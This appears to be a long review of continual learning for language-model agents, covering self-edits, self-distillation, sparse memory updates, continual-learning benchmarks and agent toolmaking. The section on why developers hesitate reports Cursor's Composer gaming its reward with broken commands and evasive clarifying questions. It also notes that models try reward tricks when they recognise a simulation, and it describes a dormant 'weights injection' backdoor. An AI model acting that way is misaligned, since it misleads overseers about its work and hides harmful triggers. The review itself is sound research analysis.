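Forgetting also occurs in language models. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which continued fine-tuning weakened domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, with greater losses in larger models across the range from 1 to 7 billion parameters. *CapTrack* (2026) compared training on legal material with training on broader, general instructions and found no consistent advantage for the general data. The general data slightly weakened instruction following, for instance, but improved the formatting of answers.

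### Models that write their own lessons

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own training data. Their system, SEAL, has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. Fine-tuning on the self-edit produces an updated model, which answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the original model trains on the self-edits that led to the best answers, so it gradually gets better at writing them.

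With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on questions about a single passage was 32.7% before any update and 33.5% after training on the passage itself. Training on self-edits from a model without the outer loop raised it to 39.7%, and training on SEAL's self-edits raised it to 47.0%. Training on text written by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. The form of the training text evidently matters, because training on the passage alone barely helped.

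In a second test, a 1-billion-parameter model chose how to alter a puzzle's examples and what training settings to use. It produced five of these self-edits for each of eight ARC puzzles. After training with SEAL, 29 of the 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that a good hand-made configuration could solve, so the result is weak evidence about performance on ARC as a whole.

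SEAL does not prevent forgetting. When the researchers applied self-edits for one passage after another, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. The method is also slow, because testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round of 50 passages with five self-edits each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one at a time. Each passage also needs questions with known answers. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up on an 8-billion-parameter model, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but limits its own self-edits to training data and settings, as SEAL does.

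### A model as its own teacher

Self-distillation addresses forgetting more directly. In Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues' *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), one model plays both student and teacher. The student sees only a question $x$, while the teacher also sees an expert's worked answer $c$. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

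$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

where $\pi$ gives the probabilities of possible answers and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. (In practice, swapping the two sets worked better.) The student practises on answers it would naturally give, and the teacher's answers stay fairly close to them, so training has less reason to disturb the rest of the model. On a tool-use task, the teacher differed from the original model by 0.68 on this measure, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the experts' answers.

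In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, then tool use, then medical reasoning. The model kept its earlier skills as it learned new ones through self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning it began to lose each skill once training moved on to the next.

In a separate test of learning new facts, the model was trained on articles about natural disasters in 2025. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly after self-distillation and 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that used the facts indirectly, it scored 98% and 80%. The unchanged model did slightly better than the self-distilled one when it was given the right article to read, scoring 91% and 100% on the two sets of questions.

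Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and did not eliminate forgetting. It also required a model good enough to learn from the example in its context. It scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion parameters, but 4 points higher on one with 7 billion and 7 points higher on one with 14 billion.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message, rather than an expert answer, as the teacher's extra information, so that the agent learns from its own experience. If a customer replies that 1900 wasn't a leap year, the model can reconsider its answer given that correction and train on the difference. On real conversations, this improved instruction following without degrading other capabilities.

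### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, limit which weights can change. They replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a million small memory slots. The model consults only a few of them for each token. For each batch of new material, the method picks slots that the batch uses heavily but ordinary text rarely uses, and leaves everything else fixed. It ranks slot $i$ by

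$$\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{b_i+1}$$

where $c_i$ counts how often the new batch uses the slot, and $b_i$ is the number of background batches that use it, out of $|B| = 1{,}000$. A slot that every background batch uses scores zero, however useful it is for the new material. In the delivery example, this would be like adding a third weight for heavy domestic parcels and setting it to 2, with $a$ and $b$ unchanged.

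After the researchers trained the model on 1,000 trivia facts, its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with a LoRA adapter and 11% with sparse updates. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. But an agent could look facts up instead, and the experiment did not test skills such as coding. A successor, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds memory layers to pretrained models and again finds much less forgetting than with full fine-tuning.

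These experiments are small by current standards. Self-distillation was tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters, while the open model Kimi K2.6 has a trillion. The results are hard to extrapolate to larger models, which may be better teachers but may also have more existing abilities to lose.

### Weights against context

Mirtaheri and colleagues directly compared the two places for storing experience. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a set of simulated apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The agent made 16 scored attempts at each task before learning anything from it, so its score measured what it had carried over from earlier tasks. They ran the tasks in five different orders in each environment. The versions that stored experience in context kept past attempts as raw logs.

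| What carried over between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights changed by self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Weights changed by reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Past attempts kept in context (best version) | 49.4% |
| Past attempts in context and reinforcement learning (best version) | 51.6% |

Even the weakest context version scored 43.5%, well above reinforcement learning alone. Self-distillation did slightly worse than no learning, and its score on the simulated apps fell from 57.7% to 44.8%. Its success with expert answers apparently doesn't carry over to an agent's own attempts, at least with this model.

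Reinforcement learning added only 2.2 points to the best version that had past attempts in context, but it changed how the agent worked. On database tasks, agents with past attempts in context increasingly submitted answers without running a query first. With reinforcement learning, they went back to running queries before answering.

Of the available results, this one comes closest to the test Xu and colleagues want, but it doesn't settle their claim. The sequences had only 21 to 44 tasks, and the longest was in the only environment where reinforcement learning alone slightly beat context alone (33.1% against 32.7%). The experiment didn't measure whether the retrained models lost unrelated abilities. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite *CLaaS* as finding the opposite on a different kind of task, following instructions under adversarial conditions.

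### Why developers hesitate

Cost is one reason not to keep training a deployed model. Cursor has enough traffic to justify training every few hours, but most companies don't, and a LoRA adapter generally has to be retrained when a company switches to a new model. Notes are easier to transfer between models. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that an agent with fixed weights and an external memory had 2.6 times the success rate of a version that only searched a fixed collection, and that other models could benefit from the same memory.

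Constant updates make safety testing harder. If a government institute takes a week to examine a model that changes every five hours, the developer may have released more than thirty newer versions by the time the institute finishes. Automatic tests before each release, which Cursor runs, help, but checking for regressions is narrower than searching for dangerous abilities.

Live training can also teach a model to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue a broken command on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both problems and corrected the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation. Real users only help, however,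 if the developers are watching the right measurements. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there to get a better reward.

A shared model could absorb one customer's confidential code and reproduce it for another. A separate adapter for each customer would contain the risk, but each adapter would have much less data to learn from, and deleting a particular secret from it would still be difficult.

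Attackers could also feed a model bad data. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* warns that malicious users could easily push a model towards racism if it updated on everyone's feedback. The blogger Goedecke describes a subtler attack, "weights injection", in which someone plants a behaviour that stays dormant until the model gains access to something valuable, such as a payment system. Developers can filter the data and test each update, but a test will miss a dormant behaviour unless it includes the trigger.

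## Tests of whether agents improve with experience

The evidence that an agent has learned is in its later work, whether it stores its lessons in notes or in weights. A high score may reflect what a strong model could already do, and a rising score may reflect easier tasks, so researchers compare stateful runs, in which the agent keeps its lessons, with stateless runs, in which it doesn't.

The difference between the two scores is hard to compare across tasks, however. An agent that scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience has plenty of room to improve, and one that scores 0.80 has little. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore divide the improvement by the room available, a measure they borrow from research on teaching:

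$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{stateful score} - \text{stateless score}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{stateless score}}$$

If an agent scores 0.40 without retained experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum score is 1, its normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. An agent that goes from 0.80 to 0.82 has a normalised gain of 0.02/0.20, or 10%. The second agent is much better at the job despite its smaller gain, so test results should include the score as well as the gain.

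The result also depends on where the maximum is set. If no agent could realistically score above 0.70 on the first task, the same improvement would be half of what was possible. Near the top of the scale, small chance differences in score also have a large effect. If the second agent's stateless run had scored 0.82, its gain would have been zero.

### Six tasks with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026, has 301 problems in six sequences. Agents fix bugs in two Python projects, map the channels in use on a radio band, estimate survival rates for a fictional disease, query a database, play poker and forecast furniture sales. The problems in a sequence share hidden structure, such as an opponent's betting habits, that a model could not have learned in training. Two or three specialists reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that experience should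 help.

In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about a collection of Amazon products and reviews. Nobody tells it how the database is laid out, and the layout is awkward. For example, prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent can run up to 15 queries before answering each question. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries the agent used, so a correct answer after three queries scores 0.8. An agent that remembers where the prices are and what units they use can answer later questions with fewer queries.

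After question 20, the database changes. One table gets a new name, and the electronics table gets a second price column with updated prices, while the old column stays. An agent that relies on what it learned earlier can run a query that works without error but returns an out-of-date price.

Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 did best on this task. It scored 22.05 points out of 40 with its experience and 8.20 without it, so its normalised gain was 13.85 of a possible 31.80 points, or 43.6%.

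Sonnet 4.6 with its whole conversation kept in context had the highest average gain across all six tasks, at 25.4%. It learned quickly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, but hardly at all in bug fixing, poker and the survival estimates. The specialists had judged that the survival task could be learned, but coincidental patterns in the individual studies seem to have misled the agents.

To reach the maximum gain on the database task, an agent would have to answer every question correctly without running any queries, which no amount of learning makes possible on the first question. A gain of 25.4% therefore doesn't mean that the agent learned a quarter of what it could have. A human baseline would give a more realistic ceiling, and according to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, the company is helping to produce one for some of the tasks.

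### Does plain context beat memory systems?

The main finding of Asawa and colleagues is that keeping the conversation in the model's context works better than using systems built to manage memory. They tested five set-ups with the same model, GPT-5.4. The reward column in the table uses a scale where 0 is the score of stateless GPT-5.4 and 100 is the maximum.

| What GPT-5.4 used to carry experience | Gain, June paper | Reward, June paper | Gain, November leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
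|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 18.9% | $18.4 |
| Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% ± 6.4 | 22.4% | $18.3 |
| Codex (one run) | 14.6% | 6.6% | 12.0% | $27.2 |
| ACE playbook | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% ± 2.7 | 7.7% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% ± 3.3 | 15.6% | $14.3 |

Mem0 extracts facts from each step and retrieves the ten most relevant for the next one. The Mem0 agent improved on its stateless baseline by as much as the agent with plain context did. It still earned less reward, because its stateless score was lower, but the intervals are wide and overlap. The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty, because each stateless baseline comes from a single run.

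ACE scored lower than plain context at more than three times the cost, and the difference in score is probably not due to chance. ACE's results varied by task, though. On the radio task, which has 90 scans worth up to one point each, its playbook added 0.02 points, while plain context added 26.4. On bug fixing, ACE had the highest score of all twelve systems. Overall, the results show that no memory system clearly beat plain context with this model and that at least one did clearly worse, which is a narrower claim than the headline.

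On 25 November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems, none using a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Code and plain context, both using Sonnet 4.6, tied for the top gain at 24.1%.

A large gain can make an agent that starts badly look better than it is. On the survival task, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of any system but also the lowest score, because it did even worse without its notes. At poker, the same system did worse with its notes, winning 115 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) over 120 hands, compared with 317 without them.

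### Keeping old lessons and picking up new ones

Asawa and colleagues also split each gain into two parts, *stability* and *plasticity*. Stability is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, when the agent has only older experience to draw on. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, once the agent has seen something of the new conditions. In poker, for example, the opponent changes several times, and two earlier opponents return. An agent that plays well on the first hand against a new or returning opponent shows stability, and one that adjusts over the next few hands shows plasticity.

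Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable but slower to adapt. Plain context and Claude Code were generally the most plastic. GPT-5.4 had almost no stability with either plain context or ACE, so nearly all of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. But the stability figures are based on few problems. In the database task, only two of the 40 questions count towards stability, and the agent answers the first of these before it has any experience.

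One agent in the sales task lacked stability because it kept reacting to the latest result, even though it had years of sales data to steady its estimate. After deciding that it had overestimated demand in New York, it forecast flat sales of about 228 king-size bed frames a year for the next five years. The next round's feedback suggested that this was too low, so it forecast growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580.

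### Professional work in five steps

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, has 120 tasks from 12 fields. Each task has five levels, for a total of 600. Later levels draw on earlier ones, and the agent has to pass each level to unlock the next. In one task, a chip company uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent lists the later bug fixes that affect the company's chips, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fix to the old design, checks its security, and writes notices for customers.

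Seventeen combinations of harness and model took the Exam twice. In the first run, they had one attempt per level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirement it had missed and could revise its work once. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second. The median improvement was 5.3 percentage points and the largest was 13.2, for Sonnet 5, though one system did slightly worse in the second run.

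This improvement doesn't measure learning across tasks. Agents kept their notes between tasks in both runs, so neither run was stateless. The difference was that they got feedback and a second try at the same level. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for long streams of tasks, classes a retry as adaptation within a turn and counts only better work on later items as self-evolution. The Exam's designers acknowledge that measuring the value of retained knowledge would take a separate, stateless comparison.

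The scoring is strict, so a completion rate below 50% doesn't show that agents learn poorly either. A level has 27 requirements on average, and the agent must meet all of them. If it met each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 58% of such levels. The grader, also an AI agent, agreed with human judges on 96.9% of requirements. That is nearly one disagreement per average level, and a single wrong mark can fail the whole level.

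Levels that an agent never reaches also count as failures. Opus 5 passed 286 of the 378 levels it reached in the second run, or 76%. An agent that never learned and had a constant 75% chance of passing each level would complete 46% of all levels and finish 24% of the tasks. Opus 5 completed 47.7% and finished 23.3%. Later levels have more requirements, so Opus 5 may have learned enough to offset the extra difficulty, but the completion rate isn't enough to tell whether it did.

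The Exam's designers also spell out their five cumulative tiers of learning ability:

| Tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Learns under fixed rules about what to keep and when to update |
| 2 | Decides for itself what to learn and how, within one family of tasks |
| 3 | Adapts its way of learning to unfamiliar fields |
| 4 | Designs and checks its own investigations of a research problem that someone else supplies |
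| 5 | Sets its own research goals and decides which problems to pursue |

They place the memory features of current agents such as Codex at tier 1, with signs of tier 2 when the agent chooses what to save. People wrote every assignment in the Exam, so even a perfect score on the standard form would not show that an agent had reached tier 5.

### Games that defy common sense

Another drawback of professional tasks is that they can't show whether an agent has learned something new. An agent that gets better at bookkeeping may only be drawing on knowledge already in its model. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 20 new text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, while working hard does nothing for the player's career.

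Agents play each game five or ten times. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change each time while the rules stay the same, so repeating an old sequence of moves isn't enough. The researchers measure learning as the average score in the last two or three rounds minus the average in the first two or three. They also compared ways of carrying experience from one round to the next, including a control that carried nothing:

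| What the agent carried forward | Learning gain, Kimi K3 | Learning gain, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 |
| Full histories of earlier rounds | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Written reflections (Reflexion) | +14.8 | +11.6 |
| Short reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | +8.3 | +12.3 |
| A revised prompt and helper program (EvoTest) | +1.8 | +9.4 |
| Workflows from successful rounds only | +4.8 | +0.7 |

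Without memory (the first row), scores stayed flat or fell, so the gains in the other rows can't be due to the games getting easier. This makes the test some of the clearest evidence that agents can learn from experience. Full histories worked best with Kimi K3, but with Opus 5 three methods scored nearly the same. In one failure, an agent combining ingredients to make gems got a single bad result and wrote a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked.

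In a comparison of 11 models on one harness, higher-scoring models again did not always improve more. Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, at 61.0, and improved by 23.0 points. Qwen 3.8 Max improved by 25.2 points but averaged 51.1. This measure doesn't adjust for how much room each model had to improve, and Qwen may simply have had more.

Li and colleagues report that the best human players had a higher peak score than any agent, 84.3 against 80.1 for Opus 5.5. But they chose the top humans by peak score, which favors the humans in this comparison. The average peak of the top five was 75.1, below Opus 5.5's, and even the top group's average score over all rounds, 53.5, was lower than the model's 61.0.

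### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of what the harness keeps

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, also puts agents into unfamiliar games, but these are visual, and the agent has to work out the goal as well as the rules. In early results, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to the blogger ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. The Decoder later reported that Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, beating the previous record of 7.8% set by GPT-5.6 Sol.

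The best models have now nearly solved the benchmark. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs it, listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Smaller models are far behind, with Inkling 2 Small at 2.6%. Tufa Labs won the separate contest, whose results came out on 4 December, with 72.6% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

Some of the rise comes from better models and some from harnesses that keep more of the model's earlier work. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a harness that retained GPT-5.6's reasoning between requests and shortened long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. With a harness that preserved its reasoning, it cost less and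 scored 99.9%, even at a lower effort setting. GPT-6.2's perfect score also needed such a harness.

This meant the scores might not be comparable. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, said general-purpose settings were fair if every customer could use them, but harnesses built for the benchmark were not. He accepted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue".

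The Astra result fits the evidence that agents often do better with a fuller record than with a summary. However, ARC-AGI-3 has no stateless control, and it measures what an agent works out within one game. A perfect score shows that the agent can master an unfamiliar game while playing it, which no model could do in the spring, but not that playing one game makes it better at the next.

### Ordinary tasks in a stream

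Games with hidden rules are designed to reward memory, but everyday work may not reward it. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) took 50 tasks from each of six existing benchmarks, covering software repair, web research, customer support and other work. It tested five ways of accumulating experience, including ACE, with three models. The agents had no access to correct answers and had to judge their own results. They worked through the tasks in three arrangements: with a separate memory for each benchmark, with one memory carried from benchmark to benchmark, and with all 300 tasks shuffled together.

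The three average gains were 1.37, 0.75 and 0.90 percentage points. On a set of 50 tasks, one point is half a task. In 44 of 135 comparisons, the agent did worse with its experience than without it.

The results behind these averages varied by model and method. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.4 points and Opus 4.7 gained 1.2, while GPT-5.4 lost slightly in every arrangement. ACE gained 2.28 points when each benchmark had its own memory but lost 1.26 when the tasks were shuffled. The loss probably occurred because ACE puts its whole playbook in the prompt, including advice for other kinds of work. A-Mem, which retrieves only the entries that seem relevant, was the best method for GPT-5.4 and the worst for Gemini.

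Yan and colleagues suggest that a weaker model fills its memory with failures and so has little to learn from. That may partly explain AgentStream's small gains, but GPT-5.4 gained about 20% of its headroom on Continual Learning Bench with both Mem0 and plain context, so it can learn from experience in some settings. The choice of tasks is another likely reason. Asawa and colleagues refused to build their benchmark by stringing together existing tasks, because designers deliberately make such tasks varied and independent. Repairing one program may teach an agent nothing about the next. AgentStream's results are therefore a rough guide to what users can expect from switching on memory for mixed work, but they don't show how well agents learn when earlier tasks are relevant to later ones.

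### Faster research, but rarely better results

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on small machine-learning projects, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind some data. Each agent worked through streams of three to five related projects, usually with 30 minutes per project. One version kept its conversation, code and results from project to project, while the other started each project afresh.

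All five agents searched more efficiently with their experience, with gains ranging from 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 21.3 for Kimi K3. Search efficiency here is the best score an agent had reached at each moment, averaged over the 30 minutes, so it heavily rewards speed. If two agents each find only one solution, worth 80 points, but one finds it after 5 minutes and the other after 15, they average 66.7 and 40 points, although both finish with 80.

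A quarter of the way through the time limit in the experiment, agents with experience led agents without it by 24.0 points on average. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points better with experience, while the other four agents finished between 0.9 points worse and 0.4 points better. Experience mainly helped agents reach a first working solution sooner, by about nine minutes for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers adjusted for the timing and quality of that first solution, no agent kept an advantage.

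A faster start helps when time is short, but it could come from reusing old code rather than from insight into the problem. To separate these explanations, Qin and colleagues ran one stream in which every agent started each project from scratch and could receive only written summaries of earlier experiments. Some agents got summaries from the same stream, some got summaries from an unrelated one, and some got none. The unrelated summaries served as a control because any written advice might change how an agent works. Compared with unrelated summaries, relevant ones improved the first solution for three of the four models but made the overall search less efficient for those same three. They did not reliably improve the final result for any model.

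Most of these comparisons come from a single pair of runs. In repeated runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the efficiency gain varied by up to 7.1 points, so the smaller gains could be partly luck. The finding that experience helps early but the benefit fades by the deadline is more convincing, because it held on average across the agents.

### What no test covers

The tests with a stateless control all show that experience can help, and that how much it helps depends on the model, the harness and how much the tasks have in common. They also show that the highest-scoring agent isn't necessarily the one that learns most. No test found one way of storing experience that works best for every model and task.

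All of these tests are short compared with a job. The agents in Continual AutoResearch normally had at most two and a half hours for a stream, though one experiment allowed five, and those in Learn2Play Bench played a game at most ten times. The longest run in the Exam took 102 hours of working time, just over four days. The Exam has yet to be run with a stateless control. All of these benchmarks except ARC-AGI-3 tested only agents whose weights stayed fixed. The benchmarks also did little to check whether agents had lost earlier abilities, although the poker task brings back old opponents.

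An agent that worked at the online shop from January to June would face problems that hardly arise in a few days. It would build up thousands of notes, many of them out of date because the developers had changed the code. The shop might also switch models halfway through, and the new model would have to work from the old one's notes. None of these tests can show whether the agent would be better at its job in June than in January, or by how much.

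## How agents make their own tools

An agent that has learned about leap days can store the lesson as written advice or as a program that checks dates. The model has to find, interpret and correctly apply the advice every time, whereas the program runs the same way each time, so any error in it will also recur.

### Four degrees of toolmaking

When people say an agent makes its own tools, they can mean anything from a few throwaway lines of code to a library that grows for months.

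| Degree | At the online shop | What is left the next day |
|---|---|---|
| One-off script | The agent writes ten lines that try one date on the sign-up form, and runs them once | Nothing |
| Tool reused within a task | It writes a checker that takes any form and any dates, and runs it on three forms | Nothing |
| Tool saved for later tasks | The harness keeps the checker for future jobs | The checker |
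| Managed library | The harness also tests new tools, merges duplicates and removes tools that fail or go unused | A maintained set of tools |

If a coding agent writes a helper script and runs it on several forms, the script is a tool, even if the agent deletes it afterwards. A script that ran only once is one-off code, whether or not the agent kept the file. The hardest case is a script that could handle any form but ran on only one. It seems safer not to count it as a tool, because almost any script can be written to accept a different input.

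*Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) describes another borderline case, in which an agent searches a database with code that stays in its context. The agent can reuse this code within a task by copying and revising parts of it, but nothing carries over to the next task.

### One tool from request to repair

*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called UCT that covers most stages of a tool's life cycle. The date checker shows how such a system works.

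The agent needs to try six dates on three forms and finds no suitable tool. Before writing one, it makes sense to check whether existing tools could be combined to do the job. *EvoSpatial* (2026), a system for spatial reasoning, creates a new helper only if the existing tools can't do the computation alone or in combination. In UCT, when no existing tool will do, the model writes a "build ticket" summarising the task and the missing function.

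A separate process handles the ticket, so its drafts and error messages don't fill the context of the main job. The model writes the checker and a test script together, and the harness runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little damage. The first draft crashes on an empty date field. A second model, the critic, reads the code and the error and suggests a fix. The first model then rewrites the checker, and the harness accepts it only when the tests pass and the critic approves. The critic is there to catch errors the tests miss, since the same model wrote both the code and the tests. If that model treats 2000 as a non-leap year, for example, both may contain the same error.

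The harness stores the checker with its instructions, test results and a list of the software it needs. When a job about gift vouchers arrives the next week, the harness finds the checker by its description and makes it available to the model.

The voucher form puts the month before the day, so the checker misreads 02/03. The agent adds an option for the order of day and month. Overwriting the original checker could break other jobs that use it. *DexAgent* (2026), a robotics system, avoids this by saving each improved tool as a separate copy. But the library then holds two date checkers, and the agent has to choose between them.

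### Early toolmakers

Three papers from May 2023 established most of this cycle. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had an expensive model write tools for a cheap one. They gave GPT-4 three worked examples of one type of problem, such as finding a time when everyone can meet, and it wrote a Python function to solve problems of that type. It then used three more examples to write tests, which also showed how to call the function. GPT-3.5 Turbo used the function on 240 new problems of the same type.

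With the tools, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 18.9% to 100% on scheduling, and from 61.6% to 99.6% on tracking shuffled objects. On puzzles about the order of five objects, it rose from 66.4% to 79.7%, still below the 88.8% that GPT-4 achieved by reasoning without a tool. The savings could be large, because a GPT-4 call cost over 15 times as much as a GPT-3.5 Turbo call. If a tool took ten GPT-4 calls to make, making it and using it on 240 problems would cost about the same as 390 GPT-3.5 Turbo calls. Using GPT-4 for all 240 problems would cost about the same as 3,600.

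Making the tools required the stronger model. On three of the six tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to produce a valid tool in any of five attempts, while GPT-4 succeeded in three or four. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly decided whether a problem needed a new tool about 96% of the time. These problems fell into clear categories, and a single method solved every problem in a category, so noticing a recurring part of a less orderly job is probably harder.

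*CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) had a model write a general tool and decide how to apply it to the problem in separate steps. If the code failed, the model saw the error and could revise both the tool and the way it was applied. ChatGPT solved 59.7% of a set of competition maths problems this way, compared with 53.9% when it wrote an ordinary program and could also correct errors. On problems that the researchers had designed to require new tools, the gap was smaller, at 63.8% compared with 62.0%.

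CREATOR normally wrote a new tool for every problem, so most of its tools were used only once. Qian and colleagues tested reuse separately, on 100 groups of three questions that shared a method, such as calculating profit. Accuracy was 63.0% when the model solved each question from scratch and 78.3% when it could use a correct tool from another question in the group. Thirty-nine groups improved and two got worse. But the researchers needed an answer key to identify the correct tools, which an agent at work would not have.

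### Voyager and its Minecraft skills

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built *Voyager*, an agent that kept the tools it made and used them to make more complex ones. It played Minecraft, a game with no fixed ending in which players gather materials and craft increasingly advanced items. The agent used GPT-4 with fixed weights and received the state of the game as text rather than images.

Voyager had an automatic curriculum, a programming loop and a skill library. For the curriculum, GPT-4 used a description of the agent's possessions, surroundings, health and past tasks to propose a next task that was meant to be new but not too hard. An agent in a desert might collect sand and cactus before looking for iron. Voyager chose its own tasks, but the researchers supplied the overall aim, "discovering as many diverse things as possible". Some proposed tasks were impossible, such as crafting a copper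 sword, which the game doesn't have.

GPT-4 then wrote a program for the task, using ready-made commands for actions such as mining and crafting. Its prompt also included the five most relevant skills from the library, which the new program could call. The harness ran the program and returned any errors. In one case, GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, learned from the error that no such item existed, and made a wooden axe instead. A second instance of GPT-4 checked whether the task was complete. If it was, the harness saved the program in the library under a description of what it did. If the task was still incomplete after four rounds, the agent moved on to another.

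Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested, and travelled 2.3 times as far. The researchers had adapted the other agents from systems for text tasks, and two of them, ReAct and Reflexion, never made even a wooden tool. The table gives the average number of rounds each remaining agent needed to reach four stages of the game, over three runs.

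| Agent | Wooden tools | Stone tools | Iron tools | Diamond tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |

Voyager's skill library can't explain most of its lead. Without the library, Voyager found items nearly as fast until the later stages of the game, where advanced items depend on many earlier steps and its discoveries levelled off. The choice of tasks mattered more, since replacing the curriculum with random tasks cut the number of items found by 93%. Removing the check on whether a task was complete cut it by 73%.

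In a better test of the library, Voyager started in a new world with no possessions and attempted four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. It succeeded in all 12 attempts with its library and in 11 without it. Depending on the task, it needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds with the library and 26 to 36 without it. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in four with Voyager's library. The saved programs evidently sped up later work and could help a different agent, although three attempts per task is a small sample.

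### Tools that last for one job

Later models could make useful tools in the middle of a long job. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, started with mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines that gives a model only a command line. They added instructions for making tools and a reminder after every step to consider whether a new tool would help. The tools did not have to be general. Live-SWE-agent adds scripts without changing the rest of its harness, unlike agents that permanently edit theirs.

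Some of the tools improve on standard commands. The usual command for replacing text reports success even if it finds nothing to replace, so an agent can treat a line as fixed when it hasn't changed. One agent wrote an editing tool that prints a warning when this happens. Another wrote a search tool that skips irrelevant folders, shows the surrounding code and stops after 20 matches. A third had to repair a library catalogue and wrote a program that turns the catalogue's specialised record files into readable text.

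On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, toolmaking helped all four models:

| Model | Command line only | With toolmaking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

The agents with only a command line are a fairly good control, since they used the same models and could still write one-off code. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of 731 problems with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. SWE-agent, a harness of nearly 7,000 lines with hand-made tools, solved 43.6% with the same model.

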